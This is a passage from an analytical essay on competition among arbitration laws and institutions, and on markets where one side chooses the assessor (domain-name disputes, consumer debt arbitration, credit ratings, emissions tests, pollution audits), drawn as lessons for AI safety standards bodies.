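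Judges can matter more than the text they apply. According to Morgan's comment, an interfering judiciary undermined the Model Law in India. Singapore's courts have a reputation for not interfering. MacArthur (2018), in *Regulatory Competition and the Growth of International Arbitration in Singapore*, describes a 2016 appeal ruling that reaffirmed this reputation by upholding the arbitrators' view of their own jurisdiction. Rogers notes in the Wolters Kluwer keynote that the industry press systematically reports such rulings, praising some and deriding others. A legislature can copy a statute in one session, but courts need years of decisions to build a reputation like Singapore's.

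Lawyers also reuse old clauses out of habit, because they know how those clauses work and because proposing a change can make the other side suspicious. Bargaining power matters too. In IBA's *Arbitration revamped*, a lawyer recalls that Chinese companies used to accept whatever clause the other party proposed. They have since learned what the clause does and heard more about Asian centres, so they now push for alternatives. That could move many cases to Hong Kong or Singapore even if neither changes its law.

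### England's Arbitration Act 2025

England's new Act, which took effect on 1 August 2025, amends a statute from 1996. One change affects contracts like the mining-equipment one, which is under New York law but has London as the seat of arbitration. English courts would previously have tended to apply New York law to the arbitration clause as well, because the parties had chosen it for the contract. Now English law governs the clause unless the parties expressly choose another law for the clause itself. This removes an argument that could take months before anyone considered the dispute over the broken equipment.

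The Act also lets arbitrators dismiss a claim or defence that has no real prospect of success, gives courts clearer powers to support emergency arbitrators, and limits a party's ability to reargue an objection to jurisdiction in court. Most of this saves users time. But the Act also codifies an arbitrator's duty to disclose anything that might reasonably raise doubts about impartiality, and it keeps a limited right, which parties can exclude, to appeal on points of English law. The Model Law, which over 75 countries have copied, allows no such appeal, so the most popular seat in the survey offers more court review by default.

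Germany is also considering reform. Its 2024 draft law would drop the formal requirements for arbitration agreements between businesses and permit electronic awards, according to Pinsent Masons' *Germany to become more attractive for international arbitration proceedings*. Schieferer (2025) sees the United States' 72 ICC cases in 2024 as a warning and wants California to lead the response.

We can learn almost nothing about the Act from the ICC's 2025 figures, because it applied for only five months of that year, and mostly to disputes under contracts that companies had signed long before.

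The Act's effect on London's caseload could take years to become visible. For a rough estimate, suppose the Act persuades companies to name London in 10% more new contracts, and that disputes arise evenly over the eight years after signing (both figures are invented). In the first full year, only about an eighth of disputes would come from contracts signed under the Act, so London would gain one case on top of the 78 that the ICC counted for the United Kingdom in 2025. After eight years it would gain about eight. A count of that size can easily change by nine from year to year by chance, so even the full effect could go unnoticed in a single year's statistics. A sample of new contracts would give an answer much sooner, and the caseload alone would be weak evidence for any claim in 2027 that the Act has succeeded or failed.

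### If users barely react to the rules

The evidence suggests that a sound statute helps a little, probably most where the old law was bad, but that reputation, courts and lawyers' habits matter more. Competition therefore shapes the rules less than either side of the Delaware debate supposes. A country won't lose many cases by adding a sensible duty for arbitrators or gain many by dropping a safeguard, so legislators have room to write good law or what the local bar asks for.

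The Model Law may have spread because governments overestimate the gain from adopting it, or because they fear looking backward if a neighbour adopts it first. Its text is also free and familiar, so copying it is much easier than drafting a new law. O'Hara O'Connor and Rutledge also found that US states enacted some of their reforms as coordinated packages, which they take as support for the view that lawyers shape the law for their own reasons. So rules can become similar across dozens of countries even when users hardly reward anyone for changing them. Once most rivals have the same law, adopting it no longer makes a seat stand out.

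We should expect AI companies to examine a safety standard much more closely than companies signing sales contracts examine an arbitration statute. A company signing a sales contract may never have a dispute, so a demanding procedural rule is little burden when it signs, and its managers have little reason to read the statute. An AI company would have to meet a demanding testing rule at every release, and its staff would know how many weeks that takes. It would therefore be hasty to conclude from arbitration that an AI standards body can be stricter than its rivals without losing many companies. The importance of reputation and professional advice probably carries over better, since a company that wants to reassure customers needs a certificate they recognise. That would favour well-known standards bodies over new ones with better rules, at least until a customer or an insurer starts asking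 what the certificate requires.

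## Measure which rules spread between institutions

Arbitral institutions revise their rules far more often than countries revise their arbitration statutes, and law firms brief their clients on each new edition. If competition over the content of rules matters anywhere in arbitration, it should be visible in which rules the institutions copy from each other.

### The emergency arbitrator

Suppose the US seller in the mining contract has taken the failed gearbox back to its workshop and is about to scrap it. The buyer needs the gearbox as evidence, but appointing three arbitrators takes weeks. For most of arbitration's history, the buyer would have had to ask a national court for an order, which both companies had hoped to avoid. Hanessian and Dosman point out in *Songs of Innocence and Experience* that the court's decision could effectively end the dispute, because a party that lost at this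 stage might see no point in going on.

An emergency arbitrator is one person the institution appoints to decide such a request before the regular arbitrators are in place. Under the ICC's procedure, the president of its Court first checks that the rules cover the request. The ICC then chooses the emergency arbitrator, normally within two days, and neither side has a say in the choice. The emergency arbitrator sets a timetable within another two days and decides within 15 days of receiving the file. The buyer can apply before starting the arbitration, but must then file its claim within ten days. The three regular arbitrators can later confirm, change or cancel the order. If the gearbox has already gone to a scrap dealer, the buyer may still need a court, because the dealer never agreed to arbitrate.

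The ICC offered something similar in 1990, but only to parties who wrote it into their contract, and it drew 14 cases in 24 years. The American Arbitration Association tried its own opt-in version in 1999. In 2006 its international division, the International Centre for Dispute Resolution (ICDR), became the first institution to make emergency arbitrators available unless the parties opted out. Hanessian and Dosman traced how other institutions followed.

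| Institution | Available by default since | Time to appoint | Applications by August 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICDR, New York | 2006 | 1 day | 59 |
| Stockholm Chamber of Commerce (SCC) | 2010 | 1 day | 16 |
| Singapore International Arbitration Centre (SIAC) | 2010 | 1 day | 50 |
| ICC, Paris | 2012 | 2 days | 39 |
| Hong Kong International Arbitration Centre (HKIAC) | 2013 | 2 days | 6 |
| London Court of International Arbitration (LCIA) | 2014 | 3 days | 0 |

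Changing the default greatly increased use. The ICC received 39 applications in less than five years, about 14 times the yearly rate under its opt-in version. Few people negotiating a sales contract will add a clause about emergencies, even if they would be glad of one later. The LCIA's count of zero applications is weak evidence, because its procedure covered only agreements signed since October 2014, and few of those could have led to a dispute by 2016.

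Claudia Salomon, the president of the ICC's Court, gives a more recent ICC total of 287 since 2012 in *New ICC Rules of Arbitration enhance efficiency, clarity and usability* (2026). That is about 25 a year since August 2016, or roughly 3% of the new cases the ICC now registers each year. The procedure is valuable to the few who need it, but most parties who choose the ICC will never use it.

Claimants often fail to get relief from an emergency arbitrator. Applicants got at least part of what they asked for in 30 of the ICDR's 59 cases and 5 of Stockholm's 16. By February 2016, ICC emergency arbitrators had dismissed 59% of the requests they had decided. This record probably helps make the procedure acceptable to both sides when they sign a contract.

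A few institutions did not adopt emergency arbitrators. Vienna's centre declined to add them in 2013, reportedly in part because it doubted that courts would enforce their decisions, and the leading Brazilian institutions had not added them by 2016.

### Consolidation, fast tracks and early dismissal

Consolidation merges related arbitrations into one. Suppose the seller blames the gearbox's manufacturer and brings a separate arbitration against it. Two sets of arbitrators might then reach opposite conclusions about why the gearbox failed. Under Hong Kong's rules, the institution can merge the cases if they raise a common question, come from related transactions and rest on compatible arbitration clauses. The ICC's 2021 rules would not allow this without everyone's agreement, because the two cases involve different parties and contracts. Charts such as Haynes Boone's *International Arbitration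 Rules Comparison* nevertheless list both institutions as having a consolidation rule.

An expedited procedure, or fast track, usually has one arbitrator, shorter deadlines, and fewer documents and hearings. SIAC introduced one in July 2010 and had granted 107 of 159 requests for it by the end of 2014, according to *Are All Institutional Rules Now Basically The Same?*, Wolters Kluwer's comparison of four institutions' rules from around 2015. The ICC introduced its own in 2017 and has since handled more than 1,000 fast-track cases, which have produced almost 600 awards, so its users use the fast track far more than emergency arbitrators.

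Institutions have also raised the limits below which the fast track applies or becomes available. The ICDR's limit has risen from $250,000 to $500,000 since 2014, SIAC's from S$5 million to S$10 million, and the ICC's from $2 million to $4 million. This works like a ratchet towards less procedure. Under the ICC's 2021 fast-track rules, its Court could appoint a single arbitrator even if the contract called for three. A company with a $3.5 million claim may welcome an award in six months, or may feel that it never had a proper chance to test the other side's evidence. It can opt out of the fast track if its lawyers think to do so when they draft the clause, or later if the other side agrees.

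Early dismissal lets arbitrators reject an obviously hopeless claim or defence without hearing the whole case. SIAC added it in 2016, Hong Kong in 2018, the LCIA in 2020, the ICDR in 2021 and the ICC in June 2026. It is unclear how much difference these rules made. BCLP's *2020 vision updates to the LCIA arbitration rules* acknowledges that arbitrators arguably had the power already, and the ICC had described the procedure in a guidance note for years before adding it to its rules.

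### Five institutions and six features

The table compares five institutions at the end of 2015 and in December 2026, with arrows marking changes. The 2015 entries for Hong Kong come from its 2013 rules. The second column is a judgement about whether each feature mainly protects the quality of the result, reduces or controls cost, or signals that the rules are modern.

| Feature | Main effect | ICC | ICDR | SIAC | HKIAC | LCIA | Number with it |
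|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency arbitrator | Quality | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 → 5 |
| Consolidation | Cost | Yes | Yes | No → Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 → 5 |
| Fast track | Cost | No → Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 3 → 4 |
| Early dismissal | Modernity | No → Yes | No → Yes | No → Yes | No → Yes | No → Yes | 0 → 5 |
| Review of draft awards | Quality | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | 2 → 2 |
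| Arbitrators' fees set by amount in dispute | Cost | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | 2 → 2 |

Some of these marks are debatable. An emergency arbitrator counts as quality because an award is worth little if the evidence or the money has disappeared. Consolidation also protects quality by preventing contradictory awards. Early dismissal would belong under cost if arbitrators often used it to end cases that would otherwise have gone to a full hearing.

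All five institutions shared one of the six features in 2015 and share three now, an increase from 17% to 50%. But this measure exaggerates the convergence, because it doesn't count the five as alike on early dismissal in 2015, when none of them offered it. A better measure is how often two institutions match on a feature, whether both have it or both lack it. Ten pairs and six features make 60 comparisons, of which 38 matched in 2015 (63%) and 44 match now (73%).

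The result also depends on which features we pick. Without the last two rows, the match rate would have risen from 75% to 90%. Someone who chose six features that institutions disagree about could find no convergence. The figures therefore show where the rules moved, but they don't measure how similar the rules are as a whole.

### What the institutions did not copy

The ICDR, HKIAC and LCIA have not adopted the ICC's review of draft awards, although Wolters Kluwer describes it as a key attraction of ICC arbitration and a common justification for its higher fees. To copy it, an institution would need experienced lawyers to read every award, and its users would have to wait for the review. Around 2015, SIAC's review of a final award took two to four weeks. The LCIA and ICDR offered a lighter check for clerical and similar errors.

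Institutions also still use different methods to set fees. The ICC and SIAC set arbitrators' fees mainly by the amount in dispute, while the LCIA and ICDR pay them for their time. Hong Kong's arbitration centre lets the parties choose and uses hourly rates if they can't agree. When fees depend on the amount in dispute, the parties can estimate early what they will pay, but they can be overcharged for a simple dispute over a large sum. Hourly rates may be cheaper when the sum is large, but they give arbitrators little reason to hurry. Since neither method suits everyone, an institution can attract some users by keeping the one its rivals don't offer.

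The limited publication of data is harder to explain, because many users say they want it. Respondek and Cuevas Talens (2026), in *What International Arbitration Users Really Want*, report that 59% of users expect institutions to publish anonymised data, such as the time to a final award, arbitrators' performance and decisions on challenges to arbitrators. They find that the ICC names arbitrators after awards, but that the ICC, SIAC and HKIAC all fall short of users' expectations on searchable records and reasons for appointments. Institutions do sometimes publish useful data, as the LCIA did in 2015 with figures on cost and duration, but an institution whose cases are slow has an obvious reason not to make comparison easy. Catherine Rogers's first condition for a race to the top was a market transparent enough for users to compare what is on offer, and arbitration still only partly meets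 it.

### A few large institutions

More than 150 organisations offer international arbitration or related services, but a handful get most of the work. Green's *Crowded at the Top* measures how concentrated the market was in 2019, both by the number of cases and by the money in dispute.

| Measure | By cases (17 institutions) | By value (13 institutions) |
|---|---|---|
| ICC's share | 25.4% | 50.8% |
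| Top three | 56.7% | 81.0% |
| Top four | not given | 86.3% |
| Top five | 75.8% | not given |
| Herfindahl-Hirschman Index | 1,397 | 3,167 |

The top five by cases were the ICC, the Chinese institution CIETAC, the LCIA, SIAC and HKIAC. The index in the last row is the sum of the squared market shares, so five equal institutions would score 5 × 20², or 2,000. The US antitrust guidelines that Green used treated a market as moderately concentrated from 1,500 and highly concentrated above 2,500. By cases, the market fell just short of moderately concentrated, although Green calls it an oligopoly because the top five hold more than 60%. By value, it was highly concentrated, with the ICC's share alone contributing 2,581 points.

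The second figure is probably too high. The LCIA and ICDR don't publish the total amounts in dispute in their international cases, so Green left both institutions out, which inflates the others' shares. Both measures also omit the many small institutions, though including these would change the value figures much less than including the LCIA and ICDR.

Green attributes the concentration mainly to reputation. Anyone can set up an arbitral institution cheaply, without a licence, but a new one can't buy decades of recognition. In the 2018 survey by Queen Mary University of London and White & Case, respondents most often chose an institution for its reputation, and many also mentioned their past experience with it, the efficiency of its staff and its neutrality. Respondek and Cuevas Talens report some newer demands from the series' 2025 survey. A notable portion of its respondents considered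 transparency, enforceability and accountability essential, and some were frustrated with institutions that offer little recourse against a poor or biased arbitrator.

The ICC's record shows how far reputation can protect an institution whose rules lag behind. It made emergency arbitrators a default six years after the ICDR, introduced a fast track seven years after SIAC and put early dismissal in its rules ten years after SIAC. It also charged the highest administrative fees in Green's sample for a $10 million dispute. Yet Pinsent Masons notes that its rules came top in the latest Queen Mary survey. The ICC might have done even better had it moved sooner, but it evidently had time to see what worked for its challengers and copy it.

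### Why the rules converged

All four features that spread address a problem users might have, so shared demand is the obvious explanation. It fits fast tracks best, since many parties have used the ICC's, and published data worst, since institutions have been slow to supply it even though users say they want it. The Journal of International Arbitration article *Vive la difference?* examines whether the new rules of 2009 to 2014 were similar because users everywhere had the same complaints or because something else pushed institutions to conform.

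User demand doesn't easily explain the details. The ICC, the Swiss institution and HKIAC all added emergency arbitrators in 2012 or 2013, and all gave them 15 days to decide. Stockholm had started earlier and allowed only five days. Users wanted quick decisions but had no reason to want 15 days specifically, so the later institutions probably looked at each other's drafts. A rival's text is free to copy, like the Model Law, and has already been used in some real cases.

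People also move between institutions. Kevin Nash, who now runs the LCIA, spent about 13 years at SIAC (Saluja 2026, *India in 2026 is not India in 2016*). He was still in Singapore when the LCIA wrote its 2014 and 2020 rules, so his move can't explain the similarities up to then. More broadly, large law firms handle cases under all these rules and comment on every draft. The ICC consulted its arbitration commission and national committees on the 2026 rules, and the LCIA has invited law firms and barristers' chambers to send proposals. The same lawyers probably ask each institution for similar things. To measure their influence, someone would need to check whether institutions whose drafting committees had more members in common adopted more similar rules.

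Another motive for revising rules is the fear of looking outdated. RPC's *New LCIA Rules 2014, draft in consultation* (2014) described the LCIA as under pressure to keep up after other bodies revised their rules. In Legally India's *The future of SIAC arbitration*, lawyers at Ashurst attributed SIAC's 2016 changes to a desire to secure its position as a world leader. A&O Shearman's *ICC Arbitration Rules 2026 key changes for commercial parties* mentions a perception that the ICC had fallen behind on speed. These are outsiders' views of the institutions' motives, and law firms have an interest in making each new edition of the rules sound important.

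Early dismissal is the best evidence for this fear, because institutions adopted an express rule for something arbitrators could arguably do already. An institution gets a "yes" in a comparison chart for an article in its rules, but not for a line in a guidance note. However, an express rule may change how arbitrators behave. An arbitrator who dismisses a weak claim without a full hearing risks a challenge to the award, and may hesitate unless the rules clearly allow it. Counts of applications and dismissals before and after each rule change would help settle whether express rules have this effect.

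The most plausible account combines these explanations. A real complaint gave one institution a reason to try a new rule, and the others followed because copying it was easy and being the only one without it was awkward. They didn't copy rules that would have required them to use staff to review awards, change how arbitrators are paid, or disclose figures that might embarrass them. AI safety frameworks will probably show the same pattern, with headings spreading more readily than commitments that take money or time.

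Respondek and Cuevas Talens argue that frequent rule revisions do not automatically give users a better experience. They rely partly on a 2024 survey by the Singapore International Dispute Resolution Academy, in which 93% of respondents considered efficiency important when choosing an institution, but only 42% were satisfied with the speed of arbitration. For cost, the figures were 78% and 30%. These results are a reason not to assume that a new rule is an improvement, but they don't prove that the reforms failed. A single survey can't show whether users would have been even less satisfied without them. A fast track also doesn't help a party whose dispute is too large to qualify and whose opponent won't agree to use it.

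### The revisions of 2026

The ICC's new rules, which apply to cases begun since 1 June unless the parties agreed to an earlier version, continue the move towards faster arbitration. Lewis Silkin's *The 2026 ICC Arbitration Rules* (2026) calls them the most substantial revision in recent years. Parties can now opt for a "highly expedited" procedure, in which one arbitrator issues a final award within three months of the first case-management conference, and can agree to do without written reasons. The ICC has also stopped requiring Terms of Reference, a document setting out the issues at the start of the case, which Wolters Kluwer had called an ICC trademark. Salomon reports that fewer than 25 tribunals used one in over 1,000 fast-track cases where it was optional. This is good evidence that arbitrators saw little need for it in smaller cases, but weaker evidence about large and complicated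 ones.

Other changes protect parties further or add to arbitrators' duties. Arbitrators who are unsure whether to disclose a possible conflict must now disclose it, and they have an express duty of confidentiality. Much of this moves existing guidance or practice into the rules. An emergency arbitrator can now order a party not to frustrate an application that the party has not yet heard about. Such an order could stop our seller from scrapping the gearbox as soon as it learns of the buyer's request. The emergency arbitrator must then promptly hear the seller and can withdraw the order. The Swiss rules already allowed orders without notice in 2012, when most institutions considered them too controversial.

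The ICC also cut its administrative charges for disputes under $10 million and raised some of those for larger ones, the first such increase since 2010. Competing on price is more ordinary than competing on rules, and users can check the charges in a fee table without reading the rules.

The LCIA has no general fast track yet. It consulted on new rules from 11 March to 11 May 2026, less than a year after England's new Arbitration Act took effect. Charles Russell Speechlys' *LCIA Announces Consultation on Revising Arbitration Rules* (2026) discusses the consultation alongside recent changes at SIAC and the ICC. Linklaters' *Helping to shape the next generation of the LCIA Rules* (2026) reports that the LCIA planned to publish a draft for a second round of comments later in the year. It quotes the LCIA's aim to "improve cost management, reduce procedural friction" and give arbitrators better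 tools. The Global Legal Post's *The LCIA’s future lies in careful renewal, not wholesale reinvention* reports that the LCIA is also renewing the membership of its Court, which appoints arbitrators.

The LCIA asked for suggested wording, brief reasons and practical examples on its submission form, and welcomed proposals from user groups as well as lawyers. It keeps each submission private unless the sender agrees to publication, and may publish only a selection of those it has permission to share. So outsiders may never learn whether a new rule came from companies that had suffered under the old one or from law firms that wanted London to match Singapore. If the LCIA does add a fast track, the five institutions will share four of the six features in the table, and the match rate will rise from 73% to 80%.

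## Look for cases where one side picks the rule-maker

Arbitral institutions usually need the consent of both sides. In some other markets, one side alone picks the judge or inspector, as an AI company picks its assessor, and the other side or the public has to accept the result. These markets also offer better evidence than arbitration, because researchers can compare thousands or even millions of decisions made under the same written standard.

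### Trademark owners and domain names

ICANN, which coordinates the internet's system of addresses, lets trademark owners challenge a domain name without going to court. Under its Uniform Domain Name Dispute Resolution Policy (UDRP), the owner must show that the name is identical or confusingly similar to its trademark, that the holder has no legitimate interest in it, and that the holder registered and used it in bad faith. An owner who wins can have the name transferred. The owner chooses which ICANN-approved provider handles the case, and the holder has no say in that choice. The provider normally appoints one panelist, though either side can insist on three.

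Every provider applies the same policy, but a provider can still attract trademark owners by appointing panelists who apply it generously. The law professor Michael Geist, in *Fair.com?* (2001), looked for signs of this in all 3,094 decisions up to 7 July 2001. According to his figures in IT World Canada, trademark owners won more than 82% of the time at the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) and the National Arbitration Forum, which together had 92% of the market. They won 63% of the time at a third provider, eResolution, which had 7% of the market. Geist's update, which he announced on the mailing list Politech (2002), covered 4,332 cases and found little change, though eResolution had gone bankrupt.

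Geist also compared panels of different sizes in *ICANN UDRP Raises Panelist Allocation Bias Concerns* (2001). Owners won 83% of cases with one panelist, whom the provider selects, and 60% of those with three. This gap is weak evidence of bias, because a holder with a good defence has more reason to ask for three panelists. *Repairing Trust in Domain Name Disputes Practices* (Adjibi, Avgetidis and colleagues, 2026) analyses 90,153 English-language decisions from 1999 to 2024 and finds a pattern that fits this explanation. With one panelist, owners at most providers won over 95% of cases if the holder never responded. If the holder did respond, owners usually won over 70% of cases with one panelist and less than half with three.

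The gap between providers is harder to explain away. Donahey and others disputed that owners were forum shopping, meaning choosing a provider to improve their chances. Another possible explanation for the gap is that eResolution received more contested cases. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose panelists everywhere upheld 90% of complaints that the holder ignored and 60% of those the holder contested. To produce win rates of 82% and 63%, holders would have had to ignore 73% of complaints at the two big providers and only 10% at eResolution. A difference that large seems unlikely, although the claims could have differed in other ways. The figures could also understate the difference in leniency, if owners with doubtful claims went to the lenient providers and so lowered the win rates there.

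Later studies asked how owners choose a provider. Klerman (2016), in *Forum Selling and Domain-Name Disputes*, argues that the present system rewards biased providers. The paper's data indicate that owners choose a provider because it is likely to decide in their favour, not because it is fast. Kesan and Gallo, in *The Market for Private Dispute Resolution Services*, found that both the likely outcome and speed mattered.

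Adjibi and colleagues studied the lawyers, because they file far more often than their clients do. They identified 291 law firms and other representatives that regularly alternated between providers and had enough cases to analyse. For 169 of them, the probability of choosing a provider rose with their past success there, with an average correlation of 0.35. Another 62 moved all their business elsewhere straight after a loss. These two groups together handled 26,977 disputes, or 30% of the total. The 30% is best read as an upper limit, because it includes every dispute the 169 handled, whatever the reason for each choice. A lawyer may also return to a provider because its panelists reason in a familiar way, which would raise the lawyer's win rate without any bias.

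Owners now win almost everywhere. Adjibi and colleagues estimate that they won about 92% of cases overall from 2013 to 2020, and recent attempts to link providers' market shares to how often owners win before them have been inconclusive. The lenient providers may have driven out the strict one, leaving little difference to find, or most complaints may be obvious cases of people exploiting someone else's brand. Researchers could test these explanations by giving old case files to panelists who don't know which provider handled them and seeing how often they reach the same result.

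Choosing the provider doesn't determine who decides the case. *Study on NAF Domain Name Dispute Resolution Finds Disproportionate Panelist Allocation* (Geist, 2010) reports Zak Muscovitch's finding that one panelist handled nearly 10% of almost 10,000 cases at the National Arbitration Forum. However, Adjibi and colleagues found that panelists' law firms very rarely represented the trademark owners whose cases those panelists decided. Panelists may still favor the side that brings in the work, but if so, it is rarely because the owner is a client of their firm.

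Klerman proposes letting each side strike an equal number of providers from the list. With the present five, each side would strike two and the case would go to the one left. A provider known to favour either side would lose cases, which would restore much of the pressure that joint choice puts on the ICC. ICANN has not adopted this or any other meaningful reform of the procedure.

### Lenders and credit card debts

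The National Arbitration Forum had a much larger business in consumer debt. Credit card companies put a clause in their customer agreements that sent disputes to arbitration, often at the Forum. Cardholders had to accept the clause or go without the card, and few people choose a credit card based on its arbitration clause. If a cardholder stopped paying, the lender or a company that had bought the debt filed a claim with the Forum, which selected the arbitrator unless the parties agreed on one.

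In July 2009 the state of Minnesota sued the Forum for consumer fraud, deceptive trade practices and false advertising. According to the Attorney General's *Complaint*, the Forum handled 214,000 consumer debt claims in 2006, and two debt-collection law firms filed 58% of them. The state alleged that funds controlled by Accretive, a New York investment group, later invested $42 million in the Forum. It alleged that Accretive also owned most of a debt collector that had taken over those law firms' operations. The Forum meanwhile told the public that it was not affiliated with any party.

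The alleged sales methods are more useful for judging the effects of one-sided choice, because the Forum already had its huge caseload in 2006, before the investment. According to the complaint, the Forum employed a "Vice President of Clause Placement", paid staff commissions for persuading companies to name it in their contracts, and presented arbitration to lenders as a collection tool. One presentation repeated a remark that customers ask what arbitration is and "then basically hand you the money". The Forum could hardly have sold itself this way if it had needed cardholders' consent.

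The Forum's written procedures looked neutral. It advertised "an equal opportunity to prevail" for both sides and compared its procedures favourably with a court's. After the settlement, it pointed out that Minnesota had not alleged that the arbitrations themselves were unfair (Star Tribune, *In major settlement, St. Louis Park company agrees to stop handling consumer*, 2009). The state's case was about hidden ties and misleading claims, so it doesn't establish that arbitrators decided cases wrongly. Public Justice describes repeated reports of abuse, and its lawyers say they spoke to hundreds if not thousands of consumers and their attorneys. But people who contact such a group are more likely than others to have had a bad experience.

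A high win rate for lenders wouldn't prove bias. Most people a card company pursues probably do owe something, and many never respond, so lenders would win most cases even before a fair arbitrator. The right comparison is with results in court for similar debts, especially where the customer had a real defence, such as mistaken identity or a debt already paid.

No court decided whether the allegations were true. The Forum settled less than a week after the state sued, according to the Federalist Society's *National Arbitration Forum Settlement with Minnesota Attorney General* (2009). In a later court opinion, Judge Kloppenburg describes a consent judgment in which the Forum agreed not to take part in any new consumer arbitration. The Forum admitted no fault and attributed its withdrawal to legal costs, the economy and uncertainty about future legislation. Cardholders had never been able to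 choose another arbitration provider, so they needed a public official to act for them. The Forum still handles domain-name disputes, where the trademark owner picks the provider, and is the second-largest provider after WIPO.

### Bond issuers and their ratings

Companies that sell bonds pay agencies to rate how likely the companies are to repay. Investors use the ratings for free, and regulators rely on them to limit how much risk banks and insurers take. The companies want high ratings, but investors want accurate ones. For decades two agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), dominated the market, and many policymakers hoped that more competition would make ratings better.

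Fitch, a third agency, then grew quickly, though faster in some industries than in others. In the median industry, its share of bond ratings rose from under a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used the differences between industries to test whether Moody's and S&P rated differently where Fitch had gained the most share. Their data cover 1995 to 2006 and include about 19,600 ratings of companies and over 368,000 of individual bonds.

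Where Fitch's share was 14 percentage points higher, company ratings were 0.19 of a step higher on average, as if one company in five had moved up a step, for example from A− to A. After allowing for lasting differences between companies and changes in their finances, the difference fell to about one company in nine. For individual bonds, it was about one in 17. Ratings also predicted default less well where Fitch's share was higher. In one version of the test, companies with a speculative ("junk") rating were 7.7 times as likely as better-rated companies to default within three years where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high.

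Issuers shopping for the best rating can't explain this, because Moody's and S&P rate practically every US corporate bond whether or not the issuer pays. Becker and Milbourn think competition made a good reputation less valuable. To use invented figures, suppose a flattering rating earns an agency $1 million now and carries a 5% risk of a scandal that would destroy its future profits. If those profits are worth $30 million, the expected loss is $1.5 million, and the agency makes more by being honest. If a new rival halves those future profits, the expected loss falls to $750,000, so the flattering rating becomes profitable.

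Fitch may have expanded in industries where ratings were about to rise anyway, though Becker and Milbourn found no link between its growth and an industry's profits or borrowing. They also found that companies' accounts predicted default as well as before, so default hadn't become harder to foresee. But Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, controlled for unobserved differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings. Their result doesn't explain why ratings predicted default less well, although the same unobserved differences might account for that too. Rating inflation among corporate bonds is therefore plausible but disputed. Neither study covers the mortgage securities that failed in the financial crisis.

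Competition has had better effects in related markets. Becker and Milbourn cite one study in which a second rating agency made insurers' ratings more informative, and another in which competition improved the work of stock analysts. Analysts earn their income indirectly from investors who use their advice, and their short-term forecasts soon turn out right or wrong. A bond may not mature for 20 years, so a rating agency can be too generous for a long time before anyone finds out.

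### Car owners and emissions tests

New York State requires cars to pass an emissions test at a licensed private station, which is usually also a repair shop. The car's owner picks the station, although other people also breathe the exhaust. The state fixes the price of the test, so a station can't win customers by charging less, but it can win them by passing their cars. A failed test made owners 11% less likely to return to the same station the following year, and a regular customer can be worth thousands of dollars in repairs.

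Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010. They compared stations' pass rates by the number of other stations within 0.2 miles, controlling for each car's make, model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood. Each additional rival raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. Since 7% of cars failed, that is roughly one extra pass for every 80 cars that would otherwise have failed. The first rival had about three times the average effect.

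Competition for customers seems to explain the higher pass rates in areas with many stations better than cars being in better condition there or mechanics learning tricks from one another. Bennett and colleagues looked at 442 stations that test only their own organisation's vehicles and so have no customers to lose. Pass rates at these stations did not rise with the number of neighbouring stations. Competition also did not raise pass rates for luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch stations. New stations, which have to attract customers from scratch, responded about four times as strongly to each rival as established ones did.

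A change in the test rules provides another check. A mechanic can hide a fault by erasing the codes in the car's computer, but this also resets indicators, which then stay "unset" until someone has driven the car for a while. Cars from 1996 to 2000 could take the test with two unset indicators, while newer cars could have only one, which made the trick harder to use on them. Each additional rival raised the pass rate of the older cars by 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on the newer ones. Good maintenance may also matter more for older cars, so comparing only 2000 and 2001 models would be a sharper test. Still, it is hard to think of an innocent explanation that fits all four results.

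### Factories and pollution auditors in Gujarat

None of these studies could assign competition at random. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat came close by changing who chose the auditor for some factories while the rest kept choosing their own. Since 1996 the state has required highly polluting plants to hire an outside auditor, who visits three times a year, measures emissions and reports to the regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial, conducted with the regulator, of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. A randomly chosen half of the plants followed new rules.

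| | Ordinary audit | Reformed audit |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Researchers, at random |
| Who pays | The plant, about 24,000 rupees | A common pool, at a fixed 45,000 rupees |
| Who checks the auditor | Hardly anyone | Engineering colleges, which repeat 20% of the readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

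Suppose an imaginary textile plant's chimney emits 220 units of dust, above the real limit of 150. Under the ordinary system, a proper audit costs about 40,000 rupees, so an auditor who charges 24,000 loses money by doing the work. The auditor can save money by skipping the sampling and writing down 140. An auditor who reports 220 will also probably lose the client to a competitor who is willing to report a lower number.

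Random assignment removes the threat of losing the client, because the plant can neither hire nor dismiss the auditor. A fixed fee from a common pool covers the cost of real measurements and doesn't depend on what the auditor reports. The plant could still offer a bribe, or the auditor could keep the larger fee and invent the figures as before. So a team from an engineering college may arrive unannounced, typically about ten days later, and measure the same pollutants at the same place. From the second year, auditors whose figures differed most from the college's earned 17,500 rupees less per audit than those in the more accurate half. Duflo and colleagues regard the parts as complementary. Repeat checks alone, for instance, would achieve little if plants kept hiring auditors known for leniency.

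The ordinary audits were badly wrong. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the dust limit, but repeat measurements found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' dust readings fell in a narrow band just under the limit. Plants cutting their emissions just enough to comply can't explain this, because the repeat readings didn't cluster there. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings in ordinary audits falsely showed compliance.

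The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest people. Average plant emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

The researchers introduced the parts as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed, although paying for accuracy appears to have helped. The money came from funds raised for the study, and a permanent scheme would need a levy or a public budget. The fall in pollution probably also depended on a regulator willing to act, since honest reports might have changed very little if the regulator had ignored them. In the year before the trial, the authorities had cut off water or power to about 10% of the plants.

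### The same standard, applied more loosely

| Market | Who chooses | What stayed the same on paper | What varied in practice | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
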